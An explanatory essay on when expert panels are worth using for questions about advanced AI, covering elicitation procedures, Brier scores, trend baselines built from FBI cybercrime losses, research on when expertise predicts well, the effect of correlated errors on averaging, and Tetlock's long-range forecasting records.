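# Which questions about advanced AI are worth putting to expert panels

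## What structured expert judgment is, and three kinds of question

Structured expert judgment is a method for turning the opinions of several experts into numbers that a decision-maker can use. An organiser asks each expert the same carefully worded questions, collects the answers under a fixed procedure, and combines them by a rule stated beforehand. Risk analysts use it when data are missing but someone still has to make a decision. Researchers now also ask expert panels about artificial intelligence.

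Suppose a government wants to know how well today's best AI model does on a particular test, how much AI-assisted cybercrime will cost in two years, and whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Sending all three questions to one expert panel would mostly be a waste. Anyone with access to the model can get the test score by running the test. Nobody can look up the cost of cybercrime in 2028, but fraud specialists can start from past figures, and official totals will later show whose forecast was closest. Human extinction has no past cases, and no one will be able to check the forecasts in time to learn from them. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cites a study in which a group worried about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25 and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001, a 250-fold difference.

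### How a panel works

*Elicitation* is researchers' term for getting probabilities or quantities from experts. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) call an elicitation structured only if it uses more than one expert, avoids free-form round-table discussion, and asks questions whose answers someone could in principle check. Structured elicitations share most of the following steps.

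1. Frame the question so that every expert reads it the same way. That means fixing the quantity, the date and the source that will supply the answer, and it usually takes several drafts.
2. Choose the experts. The current advice is four to ten people. With fewer than five, one odd answer can drag the average; beyond twelve, each newcomer adds very little.
3. Take private estimates, with reasons, before the experts hear one another, so that nobody simply follows the most forceful person in the room.
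4. Share the reasons. The experts see what evidence their colleagues relied on, and the organiser sometimes discovers that two people understood the question differently.
5. Let each expert revise. People tend to stick to their initial figure and move only when they hear a good argument.
6. Combine the answers into one pooled judgment, most simply by taking the mean or the median.
7. Score the estimates when the true answers arrive, if they ever do.

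Some procedures leave steps out. Roger Cooke's method, for instance, skips the discussion and weights experts by their performance on test questions.

According to research cited by Hanea and colleagues, neither credentials nor colleagues' recommendations predict who will judge uncertain facts well, so they advise recruiting experts with varied knowledge and backgrounds. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, William Sutherland and Mark Burgman argue that because policy makers treat expert estimates like data, they should test those estimates as rigorously as they test data.

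Questioning experts also takes skill. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run elicitations on climate change and nuclear power costs, imagines asking a colleague for the longest time a familiar drive to the airport could take. The colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers missing a flight because the drive took an hour, and raises the maximum to 65 minutes. Morgan asks for the extremes early and the best guess last, because people who start from a best guess tend not to move far enough away from it. Physicists have also underestimated the uncertainty in their own measurements. For more than two decades, the error ranges around the recommended value for the speed of light did not include the best value now available.

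Panels give their judgments as numbers because words hide disagreement. When members of a scientific advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the lowest probability they would call "likely", their answers varied by four orders of magnitude.

Specialists disagree about whether to combine experts' answers into a single figure. Morgan generally prefers to show the spread, because averaging the answers of experts who hold different models of how the world works can produce a figure that matches nobody's view. Hanea and colleagues agree that showing the spread is sometimes right, but think decision-makers most often need a single figure. For the two groups in the study Lohn cites, the ordinary mean of 0.25 and 0.001 is about 0.13, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.016. A seemingly arbitrary choice of rule therefore changes the answer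 eightfold, and neither result is close to what either group thinks. The choice matters much less when experts roughly agree.

The evidence for the procedure as a whole is also weaker than its formality suggests. Hanea and colleagues know of no large, well-designed experiment that compares the main protocols, and they describe much of the advice on training and facilitation as good practice that nobody has properly measured. They still think structured methods are better than informal consultation, which they dismiss as unscientific.

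### Scoring a probability forecast

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. One outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, since events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Forecasters therefore need a score they can average over many questions. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the usual one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), trying to settle a long argument among meteorologists about how to grade weather forecasts.

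In its common modern form, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is a useful baseline.

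If nine out of ten events happen, a forecaster who said 90% every time averages 0.09, one who claimed certainty every time averages 0.10, and one who said 70% every time averages 0.13. The forecaster whose stated probability matches how often the events occur gets the best score, and forecasters call this match *calibration*. No one can compute any of this before *resolution*, when the answer becomes known.

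The score works badly for very rare events. If one expert gives 0.1% to a disaster and another gives 1%, and the disaster does not occur, they score 0.000001 and 0.0001, which are both nearly perfect. Telling the two experts apart would take hundreds of comparable cases, and human extinction is a single case.

### Two baselines

A low Brier score does not prove that a panel was worth its cost, because some questions are easy. To be worth its cost, a panel has to forecast more accurately than two *baselines*, which are mechanical forecasts that cost almost nothing. The simplest is "no change", which assumes that next year will look like this year. The other is trend extrapolation, which assumes that the past rate of change will continue.

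Cybercrime is a good example because the US Federal Bureau of Investigation publishes a yearly total of the losses that victims report to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists losses of $4.2 billion in 2020, then $6.9 billion, $10.3 billion, $12.5 billion, $16.6 billion and, in 2025, $20.9 billion. In early 2025, a "no change" forecast for that year would have been $16.6 billion, more than $4 billion too low. Adding the previous year's rise of $4.1 billion would have given $20.7 billion, and a panel would have struggled to improve on that. But a year earlier the same rule would have given $14.7 billion against an actual $16.6 billion, which left some room for expert judgment to improve on it.

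A panel has forecast this series. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a recurring survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asked AI experts what losses the FBI would report if AI progress through 2030 were slow, and if it were rapid. The table compares the median answers, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), with simple baselines calculated from the FBI's totals.

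| Forecast of losses reported to the FBI | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| No change from 2025 | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Same dollar rise each year as the 2022–2025 average | $31 billion | $42 billion |
| Same percentage rise each year as the 2022–2025 average (27%) | $42 billion | $86 billion |
| Same percentage rise each year as the 2020–2025 average (38%) | $55 billion | $143 billion |
| Expert median if AI progress is slow | $35 billion | $46 billion |
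| Expert median if AI progress is rapid | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Extrapolating the trend gives a 2028 forecast of between $31 billion and $55 billion, depending on the starting year and on whether one assumes steady growth in dollars or in percentages. Both expert medians fall inside that range. Anyone who wants to test a panel against extrapolation should therefore choose the trend line before the answer is known, because choosing it afterwards makes it easy to declare either side the winner. The experts add a view on which line to believe and an estimate of how much the pace of AI progress matters. They expect losses in 2031 to be about 50% higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. That comparison may be the most useful result in the survey for a government, but it is also the hardest to score, since at most one of the two scenarios will happen.

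### Three bands of question

In *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* (2015), the political scientist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner advise forecasters to focus on questions where effort improves the forecast. These lie between "clocklike" questions, where a rule of thumb gets close to the answer, and "cloud-like" ones, where even elaborate statistical models do no better than chance. (A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, usually a generalist.) Questions for expert panels can be sorted into three similar bands, each with its own test.

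A question is *settled* if someone can get the answer before the decision is due by looking it up, agreeing on a definition or running an affordable test. The questions about the model's test score and the FBI's total for 2025 are both settled. A question about a future quantity can also count as settled if a trend line already predicts that quantity as well as any panel does.

The *middle band* holds questions that remain open after that and on which pooled judgment can add something to the baselines. The best evidence that it can is a scored record on similar questions. Without one, there should at least be a specific reason to think the experts know something the trend line leaves out, such as a new law or a new kind of fraud, and the question should resolve soon enough for someone to check the answer. Reported cybercrime losses in 2028 are a reasonable candidate.

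A question is *unknowable*, for now, if no available person or method has been shown to do better than a guess on questions of its kind. Whether humans will be extinct by 2100 is one such question. Lohn illustrates the difficulty with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on the unseen faces. You might estimate it at one in three from the faces you have seen, but that single probability doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from the roll and how much from the unseen faces. Lohn argues that ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about existential risk from AI, whereas randomness can dominate for cyber intrusions, which are common enough for statistics.

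A question can be mislabeled. Tetlock and Gardner concede that people usually find out how unpredictable something is only after trying to predict it for a while. They name two opposite errors: neglecting a question that was predictable, and wasting time on one that was not. An untested question is better treated as unknowable until someone produces a track record, but if nobody ever tries, predictable questions may be neglected.

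Questions also move between bands as time passes and new data arrive. In 2015 Tetlock and Gardner called the winner of the 2028 US presidential election impossible to forecast, and compared it to predicting in 1940 that Dwight Eisenhower, then an unknown colonel, would win in 1952. With two years to go, a forecaster can at least start from a list of plausible contenders. The FBI first counted AI-related losses for 2025, when victims reported $893 million across 22,364 complaints. One year of data gives a "no change" baseline but no trend. If the FBI keeps counting in the same way, there should be four years of data by the time the 2028 figures appear.

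Rewording a question can move it into a different band. "What will AI-assisted cybercrime cost the world in 2028?" sounds like a middle-band question, and a panel could answer it, but no one could check the answers, because nobody knows what cybercrime of any kind costs the world today. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, found published estimates ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Its *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the figure at about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and warns that the data are too poor to detect a gradual AI-driven increase directly. "Will the FBI report more than $2 billion in AI-related losses for 2028?" can be checked once the FBI publishes its figures for that year.

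The narrower question is less relevant because, as the FBI points out, many victims do not know that AI played a part. Of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams in 2025, victims linked only $632 million to AI. A rise in the reported figure could therefore mean more AI-assisted crime or more awareness of it. The organiser has to decide how much relevance to give up for an answer that someone can check.

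### When to ask a panel at all

Even a well-framed question in the middle band may not deserve a panel yet. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, gives a rule that most of the field would accept. Elicitation should build on the best available research and analysis, and an organisation should use it only when that work will still leave too little knowledge for a timely decision. Morgan adds that elicitation is neither a cheap nor an easy substitute for research. Hanea and colleagues say much the same, and expect the organiser to know what data would answer the question before calling in experts.

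The rule excludes the question about the model's test score, because the only research needed is the test itself. It allows the cybercrime question if a ministry must set its 2028 fraud budget before the 2028 losses are known. It also allows the extinction question, because the research is insufficient and governments are making decisions about AI now. But the extinction question fails a separate condition in Morgan's slides, that some people must have *predictive* expertise on the topic, not just extensive knowledge of it. Where that condition fails, methods designed for deep uncertainty, in which the parties cannot agree on the model or the probabilities, may serve a government better than a panel's average. Morgan also thinks doubts about predictive expertise should grow as a question moves from well-tested science towards the behaviour of individuals and societies. Cybercrime losses depend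 on what criminals, victims and banks do next, so the cybercrime question must meet the condition too.

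## Why experts do well on some questions and badly on others

An organiser can judge whether anyone has predictive expertise on a topic better by looking at the task than by looking at the people. Psychologists were slow to notice this because two groups of them had studied different professions. Researchers on decision-making mostly studied experts who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and were unimpressed, while researchers on cognition mostly studied experts in static subjects, such as physicists, and admired them. The psychologist James Shanteau argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that the two groups disagreed because they had studied different kinds of work.

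### Shanteau's task features

Shanteau found good evidence of expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly despite long experience. He then looked for features of the work that distinguished the two groups.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
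|---|---|
| what they judge stays still | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge how people will behave |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is hard to predict |
| everyone accepts that there will be some errors | people tolerate few errors |
| similar cases come up again and again | each case is unique |
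| they find out whether they were right | they rarely find out |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | they have only subjective impressions |
| they can break the problem into parts | they have to judge it whole |
| formulas and other decision aids are common | such aids are rare |

Unlike a share price, a sample of grain does not change while the inspector looks at it or react to the verdict. But Shanteau got his list of features by comparing whole professions, which differ in many ways at once, so the list does not show how much each feature matters or how an expert will do when half of them are present. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of his lists of professions, because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others.

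### Regularity and feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), reduced the matter to two conditions. They had expected to disagree. Klein had spent much of his career studying skilled professionals such as fire commanders, who often pick a good plan without comparing alternatives. Kahneman was known for experiments in which people's intuitions failed. After several years of discussion they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if:

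1. the environment is regular enough to contain cues that really do go with particular outcomes; and
2. the expert has had a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

A burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, and an experienced commander has seen enough fires to learn the signs. A stock trader may have just as much experience, but if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasts in the same category as share prices, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better at them than untrained newspaper readers. Signs don't have to be certain for experts to learn from them. Poker players lose plenty of hands, but good bets pay off often enough for a player to learn which ones they are.

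Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing hands in between, and so infected them and made the hunches come true.

Experts often can't tell when they have left the area where they are skilled. Auditors who are good with hard data such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated* expertise and think it is the rule. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to where their skill ends. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He remained confident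 even after results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher who can tell which experiments are likely to work may not have any special skill at predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, though, and a panel asks for considered estimates with reasons. An engineer can calculate whether a new bridge will stand without having seen similar bridges fall. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgment about major accidents, describes three advantages an expert might have: private information, an understanding of the causes at work, and unusual skill at extrapolating from past data. Understanding the causes can help even in a new situation, if the causal model is good. All three advantages are weakest where there are few relevant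 data and nobody understands the causes well, which is also where organisations are most tempted to call in experts.

### Where a formula does better

If a problem is regular enough for experts to learn, a formula may work on it too. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgments with mechanical predictions. The mechanical predictions were more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. The professionals' inconsistency explains much of the gap. In one experiment, a researcher fitted a simple statistical model to each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses, and the models were almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinicians they were based on.

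Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas have a clear advantage over people when cues are very weak, because people miss them or apply them inconsistently, and when cues are very strong, because people have occasional lapses of attention and machines don't. That leaves experts the most room to do well between these extremes, which fits the idea of a middle band of questions. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* makes a similar prediction about experts compared with novices: experts should have the largest lead on moderately structured problems and the smallest on very structured or very unstructured ones. In an experiment on a moderately unstructured problem, the experts used fewer but more informative facts than the novices, and their answers were more accurate and agreed more closely with one another.

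The record of formulas in other fields may not carry over to AI. A good formula needs many similar cases, a measurable outcome and stable conditions. AI benchmarks provide measurable outcomes, but the field changes so quickly that last year's rate of progress may be out of date. An expert who knows that a laboratory has changed its training method might therefore beat a trend line.

### Dates for human-level AI

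Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, applied Shanteau's list to AI. They first sorted predictions into four types:

- *Timelines and outcomes* say what will happen and usually when, such as that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000.
- *Scenarios* say what will follow if something else happens. One example is that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment.
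- *Plans* claim that a particular approach will work, for instance that people can build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it.
- *Issues and metastatements* are claims about obstacles or about the field as a whole, such as that AI needs a new understanding of knowledge first.

Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive belong to the first type. Armstrong and colleagues found that only one item on Shanteau's list clearly favoured such predictions, namely that people expect them to contain errors. They considered the lack of feedback the most serious problem. A researcher who predicts human-level AI in 2050 gets no feedback on that prediction for decades, and has no earlier arrivals of human-level AI to practise on.

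Armstrong and colleagues also looked at 257 past predictions about AI, which a search of the online literature from 1950 to 2012 had turned up. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Leaving out dates beyond 2100, the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years, and over a third of the predictions put the arrival 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. The researchers thought the dates looked little better than random guesses.

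Human-level AI is hard to forecast partly because nobody knows what kind of work remains. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where more effort and resources reliably bring the goal closer, from "insight", where someone has to have a new idea. Decades of growth in computing power came from grind, and forecasters could extrapolate it. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. By 2014 it had gone unproved for more than a century, and it is hard to see what trend a forecaster could have used to predict when a proof would come. Experts who disagree about whether human-level AI needs grind or insight will disagree about when it will arrive and how uncertain they should be.

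The paper's finding that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates is wrong. It repeats a result that Armstrong and Sotala published in 2012. Katja Grace pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the public dataset had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction. That label applied to 62 of the 95 predictions, and their comparison had exactly 62 "experts" and 33 "non-experts". An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a layperson who relied on experts' opinions could be counted as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

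When Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, sorted the people by what they actually worked on, the groups looked quite different. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these medians for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| Researchers working specifically on human-level AI | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |

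Predicted dates did differ with expertise, but that doesn't show that the experts' dates were more accurate. The people closest to the subject may have known more, or, as AI Impacts suggests, optimists may have been more likely to enter the field. The tendency to predict AI a couple of decades ahead partly remains after the correction. In Armstrong's own regrouping, which Grace published with the correction, 54% of predictions from researchers on human-level AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers and 13% of those from the "everyone else" group. None of this affects the argument from Shanteau's list, which didn't rely on the comparison.

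### Three AI questions compared

Organisers sometimes put easy and hard questions to the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a recent round in which panelists forecast both near-term progress on a benchmark and the arrival of artificial general intelligence. If expertise is fractionated, good forecasts of benchmark progress are only weak evidence that the same panelists can forecast the arrival of general intelligence. The table below applies some of Shanteau's features to those two kinds of question and to the fraud example.

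| Feature | A benchmark score in 12 months | Yearly losses from AI-assisted fraud | The year of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | Many earlier models' scores | One year of FBI data on AI-related losses, and a longer series for all cybercrime | None |
| Feedback | Exact, within a year | Yearly, but distorted because victims may not know AI was involved | One answer, at an unknown time |
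| Agreement on what to judge | High, if the question names the test | Partial | Low |
| Things or behaviour | Mostly things, plus laboratories' decisions | Mostly the behaviour of criminals, victims and banks | Both |
| Splitting into parts | Possible | Possible: number of victims, average loss, share involving AI | Possible, but experts dispute the parts |
| Decision aids | A trend line | A trend line for total losses | Models that rest on disputed assumptions |

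The benchmark question has the most favourable features for experts, but it isn't necessarily the best use of a panel, because the data that help experts also help the trend line. The fraud question is more promising. Its data are too poor for a formula to work well, and fraud specialists at least see new cases every week. The features of the human-level AI question give little reason to expect a skilled forecast from anyone. These are predictions about accuracy, and a scored record should override them wherever one exists.

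### The clairvoyance test

The easiest feature for an organiser to improve is agreement on what the experts are judging. An organiser can check a draft question with the *clairvoyance test*. The question passes if someone who could see every fact about the future, but could not guess what the organiser had in mind, could answer it without asking what it meant.

Even someone who could see the future couldn't answer "Will AI be as good as human software engineers by the end of 2027?" without first asking which engineers and tasks the question covers, how often the AI must succeed, and whether a person may help it. Two experts who expect the same future could therefore answer 10% and 90%.

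A tighter version could use the 50% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes to do it, that a model completes half the time. The question could become "By 31 December 2027, will METR publish an estimate of at least 200 hours for the 50% time horizon of any AI model?" The clairvoyant can nearly answer that, but might still ask what happens if METR changes its tasks or stops publishing. The next draft could count any METR estimate, whatever tasks METR used, and say that the organiser will cancel the question if METR publishes no estimates in the second half of 2027.

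As with the cybercrime question, the tighter wording covers less. Engineers also negotiate with customers and decide what is worth building, which a time horizon may not measure. Armstrong and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to extract testable claims from vague predictions about AI. The testable version usually ruled out fewer futures than the original had seemed to, and they warn against choosing a version that makes the argument look better or worse than it is. Still, vagueness can matter more than any other problem with a question. When Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the forecast gave one description of human-level AI a 50% chance of being met by 2047. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* lists 2116 for a closely related description.

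Passing the test does not make a question answerable today. "Will any human be alive on 1 January 2100?" passes easily.

### Choosing experts by reputation

Once the question is fixed, the organiser still has to decide whose answers to trust. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested the obvious method of asking the most respected people. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. The participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do. Next they answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, discussed the group's answers and answered again.

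The experts agreed closely about who was good. People's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them had correlations of 0.68 to 0.94, even in groups where most had only just met. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. After the discussion, the correlation between how highly a person was rated and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12, where a negative number means that higher-rated people made smaller errors. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

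Reputation may still have some value despite those results. Five of the six correlations after discussion were negative, and with only 13 to 25 people and a handful of questions in each workshop, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage. The practical case for using a group is stronger, because discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops, and the group's average did about as well as the most respected member or better, with one narrow exception.

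A famous example from AI is the 1956 Dartmouth conference. Its organisers, who included the mathematician Claude Shannon and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, expected ten people to make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues think that anyone at the time would have had good reason to trust the organisers over the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a combative outsider. Yet Dreyfus's 1965 prediction that the optimism would fade was much closer to the truth. Two cases chosen for their fame prove little about experts in general, but they fit what Burgman and colleagues measured.

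### What averaging can fix

If an organiser can't pick out the best expert in advance, averaging is the natural alternative. The usual argument for it rests on an identity, which Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, set out as follows:

squared error of the mean = average squared individual error − spread of the estimates

Here the spread is the average squared distance between each estimate and the mean. Fiechter and Kornell (2021) give a small example in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*. Three people miss the true value by 12, −14 and 3. Their average squared error is 116.33 and their spread is 116.22, so the squared error of their mean is the difference, 0.11. In a second group the errors are 0, −2 and 1. The average squared error is 1.67 and the spread is 1.56, so the squared error of the mean is again 0.11. Averaging helped the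 first group far more only because its members' individual estimates were far less accurate.

The identity follows from algebra, so it holds for any group, however poor its judgment. It guarantees that the mean's squared error is no larger than the members' average squared error, but the mean can still do worse than most members because a few people with huge errors can raise that average. Reia and Fontanari checked almost 10,000 sets of forecasts by professional economists and found that the mean beat more than half of the individual forecasters in less than 70% of the sets. When forecasters disagreed more about the size of the US economy, their mean forecast tended to have a larger error, so adding people with unusual opinions does not reliably improve accuracy. When they simulated forecasters with no shared bias, the mean beat most of them almost every time, which suggests that the real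 economists were making the same mistakes as one another.

A second formula shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose there are *n* experts, each expert's error has a standard deviation of *s*, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors contains *n* terms of *s*², one for each expert, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean:

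variance of the mean = *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Suppose 20 experts forecast a benchmark score and each typically misses by 15 percentage points. If their errors are independent (*r* = 0), the variance of the mean forecast is 225/20 = 11.25, and its standard error (its typical miss) is about 3.4 points. If *r* is 0.3, the variance is 225 × 6.7/20 = 75.4 and the standard error is about 8.7 points. The next table gives results for other panel sizes.

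| Number of experts | Standard error if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.3 | If *r* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 9.9 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 11.2 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, 20 experts are worth about three independent ones, and expanding the panel to 100 adds less than half an independent expert. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives a ceiling of 1/*r* for large groups, where *r* is the correlation, so at *r* = 0.3 even a very large panel is worth no more than about 3.3 independent experts.

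Correlation also makes a panel look more reliable than it is, because experts who share errors give similar answers. With *r* at 0.3, the standard deviation among the 20 answers would be about 12.5 points instead of 15. An organiser who treated the experts as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.8 points, when the real one is 8.7.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, at least for some panels. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, checked whether experts' median estimates tended to fall on the same side of the true value. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight experts in a nuclear safety study and 0.32 among five investment managers forecasting office rents. They could reject independence in about half of the panels they tested, which they thought was less dependence than many people would expect. But most of the panels where they could not reject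 it had answered few test questions, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

According to *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024), experts' errors are correlated when they share sources of information and use similar methods. Ten AI researchers who read the same papers and extrapolate the same trends will tend to make similar errors. An organiser can lower this correlation (*r*) by recruiting people who work from different evidence, which will help most panels more than adding people of the same kind.

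Shared bias is harder to deal with because adding experts does not reduce it. If every expert on the panel tends to guess 10 points too low, the expected squared error of the panel's mean is 10² plus the variance of that mean. For 20 experts with *r* at 0.3, this bias raises the typical miss from 8.7 to 13.2 points, and with an unlimited number of experts it would still be 12.9. This matters for AI because forecasters have often underestimated progress as a group.

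Feedback can reduce a shared bias that averaging leaves in place. Fiechter and Kornell showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. Their results imply that the average guess of an untrained crowd would be about 21% off, however large the crowd. A different group first did 12 practice rounds and learned the right answer after each, which brought the corresponding error down to about 5%. Counting asterisks is much simpler than forecasting AI, but an organiser can offer the same kind of practice on questions that resolve quickly, such as next month's benchmark scores. Organisers can't offer it for the year human-level AI will arrive.

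## Forecasting records outside AI

Scored forecasts show whether experts do as well at a task as its features suggest they should, but people rarely keep score over long periods. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to mark right or wrong. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check if the data are secret, untrustworthy or missing.

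Two research programmes measured accuracy, one for political forecasts and the other for technical risk assessments. More recently, forecasting platforms have started to compare the accuracy of AI systems with that of people, which matters to anyone considering paying for a panel.

### Political experts

From the 1980s, Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for future events, mostly one to five years ahead. Specialists beat chance, but they struggled to beat experts from other fields who answered the same questions, or a forecast that leaders, policies and economic indicators would go on changing at their past rate. Accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, at a speed that depended on the region, the period and the subject. Some reviewers took the resulting book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005),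 as proof that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) points out that the findings were narrower than that.

Style of thinking predicted accuracy better than credentials did. "Foxes", who drew on many partial explanations, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea.

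### Nuclear weapons and borders

During the same project, Tetlock also asked a small number of people about events up to 25 years ahead, so nobody could score all of the forecasts until 2022. In 1988, 13 forecasters judged how likely it was that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question about a similar list, plus 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change or a region would break away.

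Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if they had worked on the topic professionally. The other forecasters were well-educated generalists, so the study does not compare experts with the public. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Nuclear, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
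| True base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The "true base rate" row represents a forecast that always equals the rate at which such events turned out to happen. Nobody could have known that rate in 1988 or 1997, so beating this forecast is an achievement.

Across all three periods, nuclear specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. On border questions, specialists averaged 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Error also grew about 2.5 times as fast per year of forecast distance on the border questions as on the nuclear ones. That ratio comes from rounded coefficients of 0.005 and 0.002 a year, so the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7.

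Part of the gap between the two topics arises because borders changed more often than nuclear status did, and a forecaster who knows only the base rate gets a worse Brier score as that rate approaches 50%. A fairer comparison uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The four researchers' follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), reports AUCs for both topics, and borders were still harder to forecast. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the nuclear specialists fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while the generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from about 0.86 to about 0.75.

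The nuclear specialists were better at distinguishing the countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. Over 25 years they gave Pakistan, North Korea and India, the three that did, average probabilities of 71%, 72% and 75%, while the generalists gave all three between 51% and 54%. The generalists also gave higher probabilities than the specialists for Iraq (49% against 37%) and Taiwan (7% against 1%). Outcomes that generalists called more likely than not failed to happen 45% of the time, compared with 23% for specialists. One forecaster said in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces held most of them back, with South Asia and North Korea as the exceptions. The forecaster thought North Korea was 5 to 10 years away, and it tested its first bomb nine years later.

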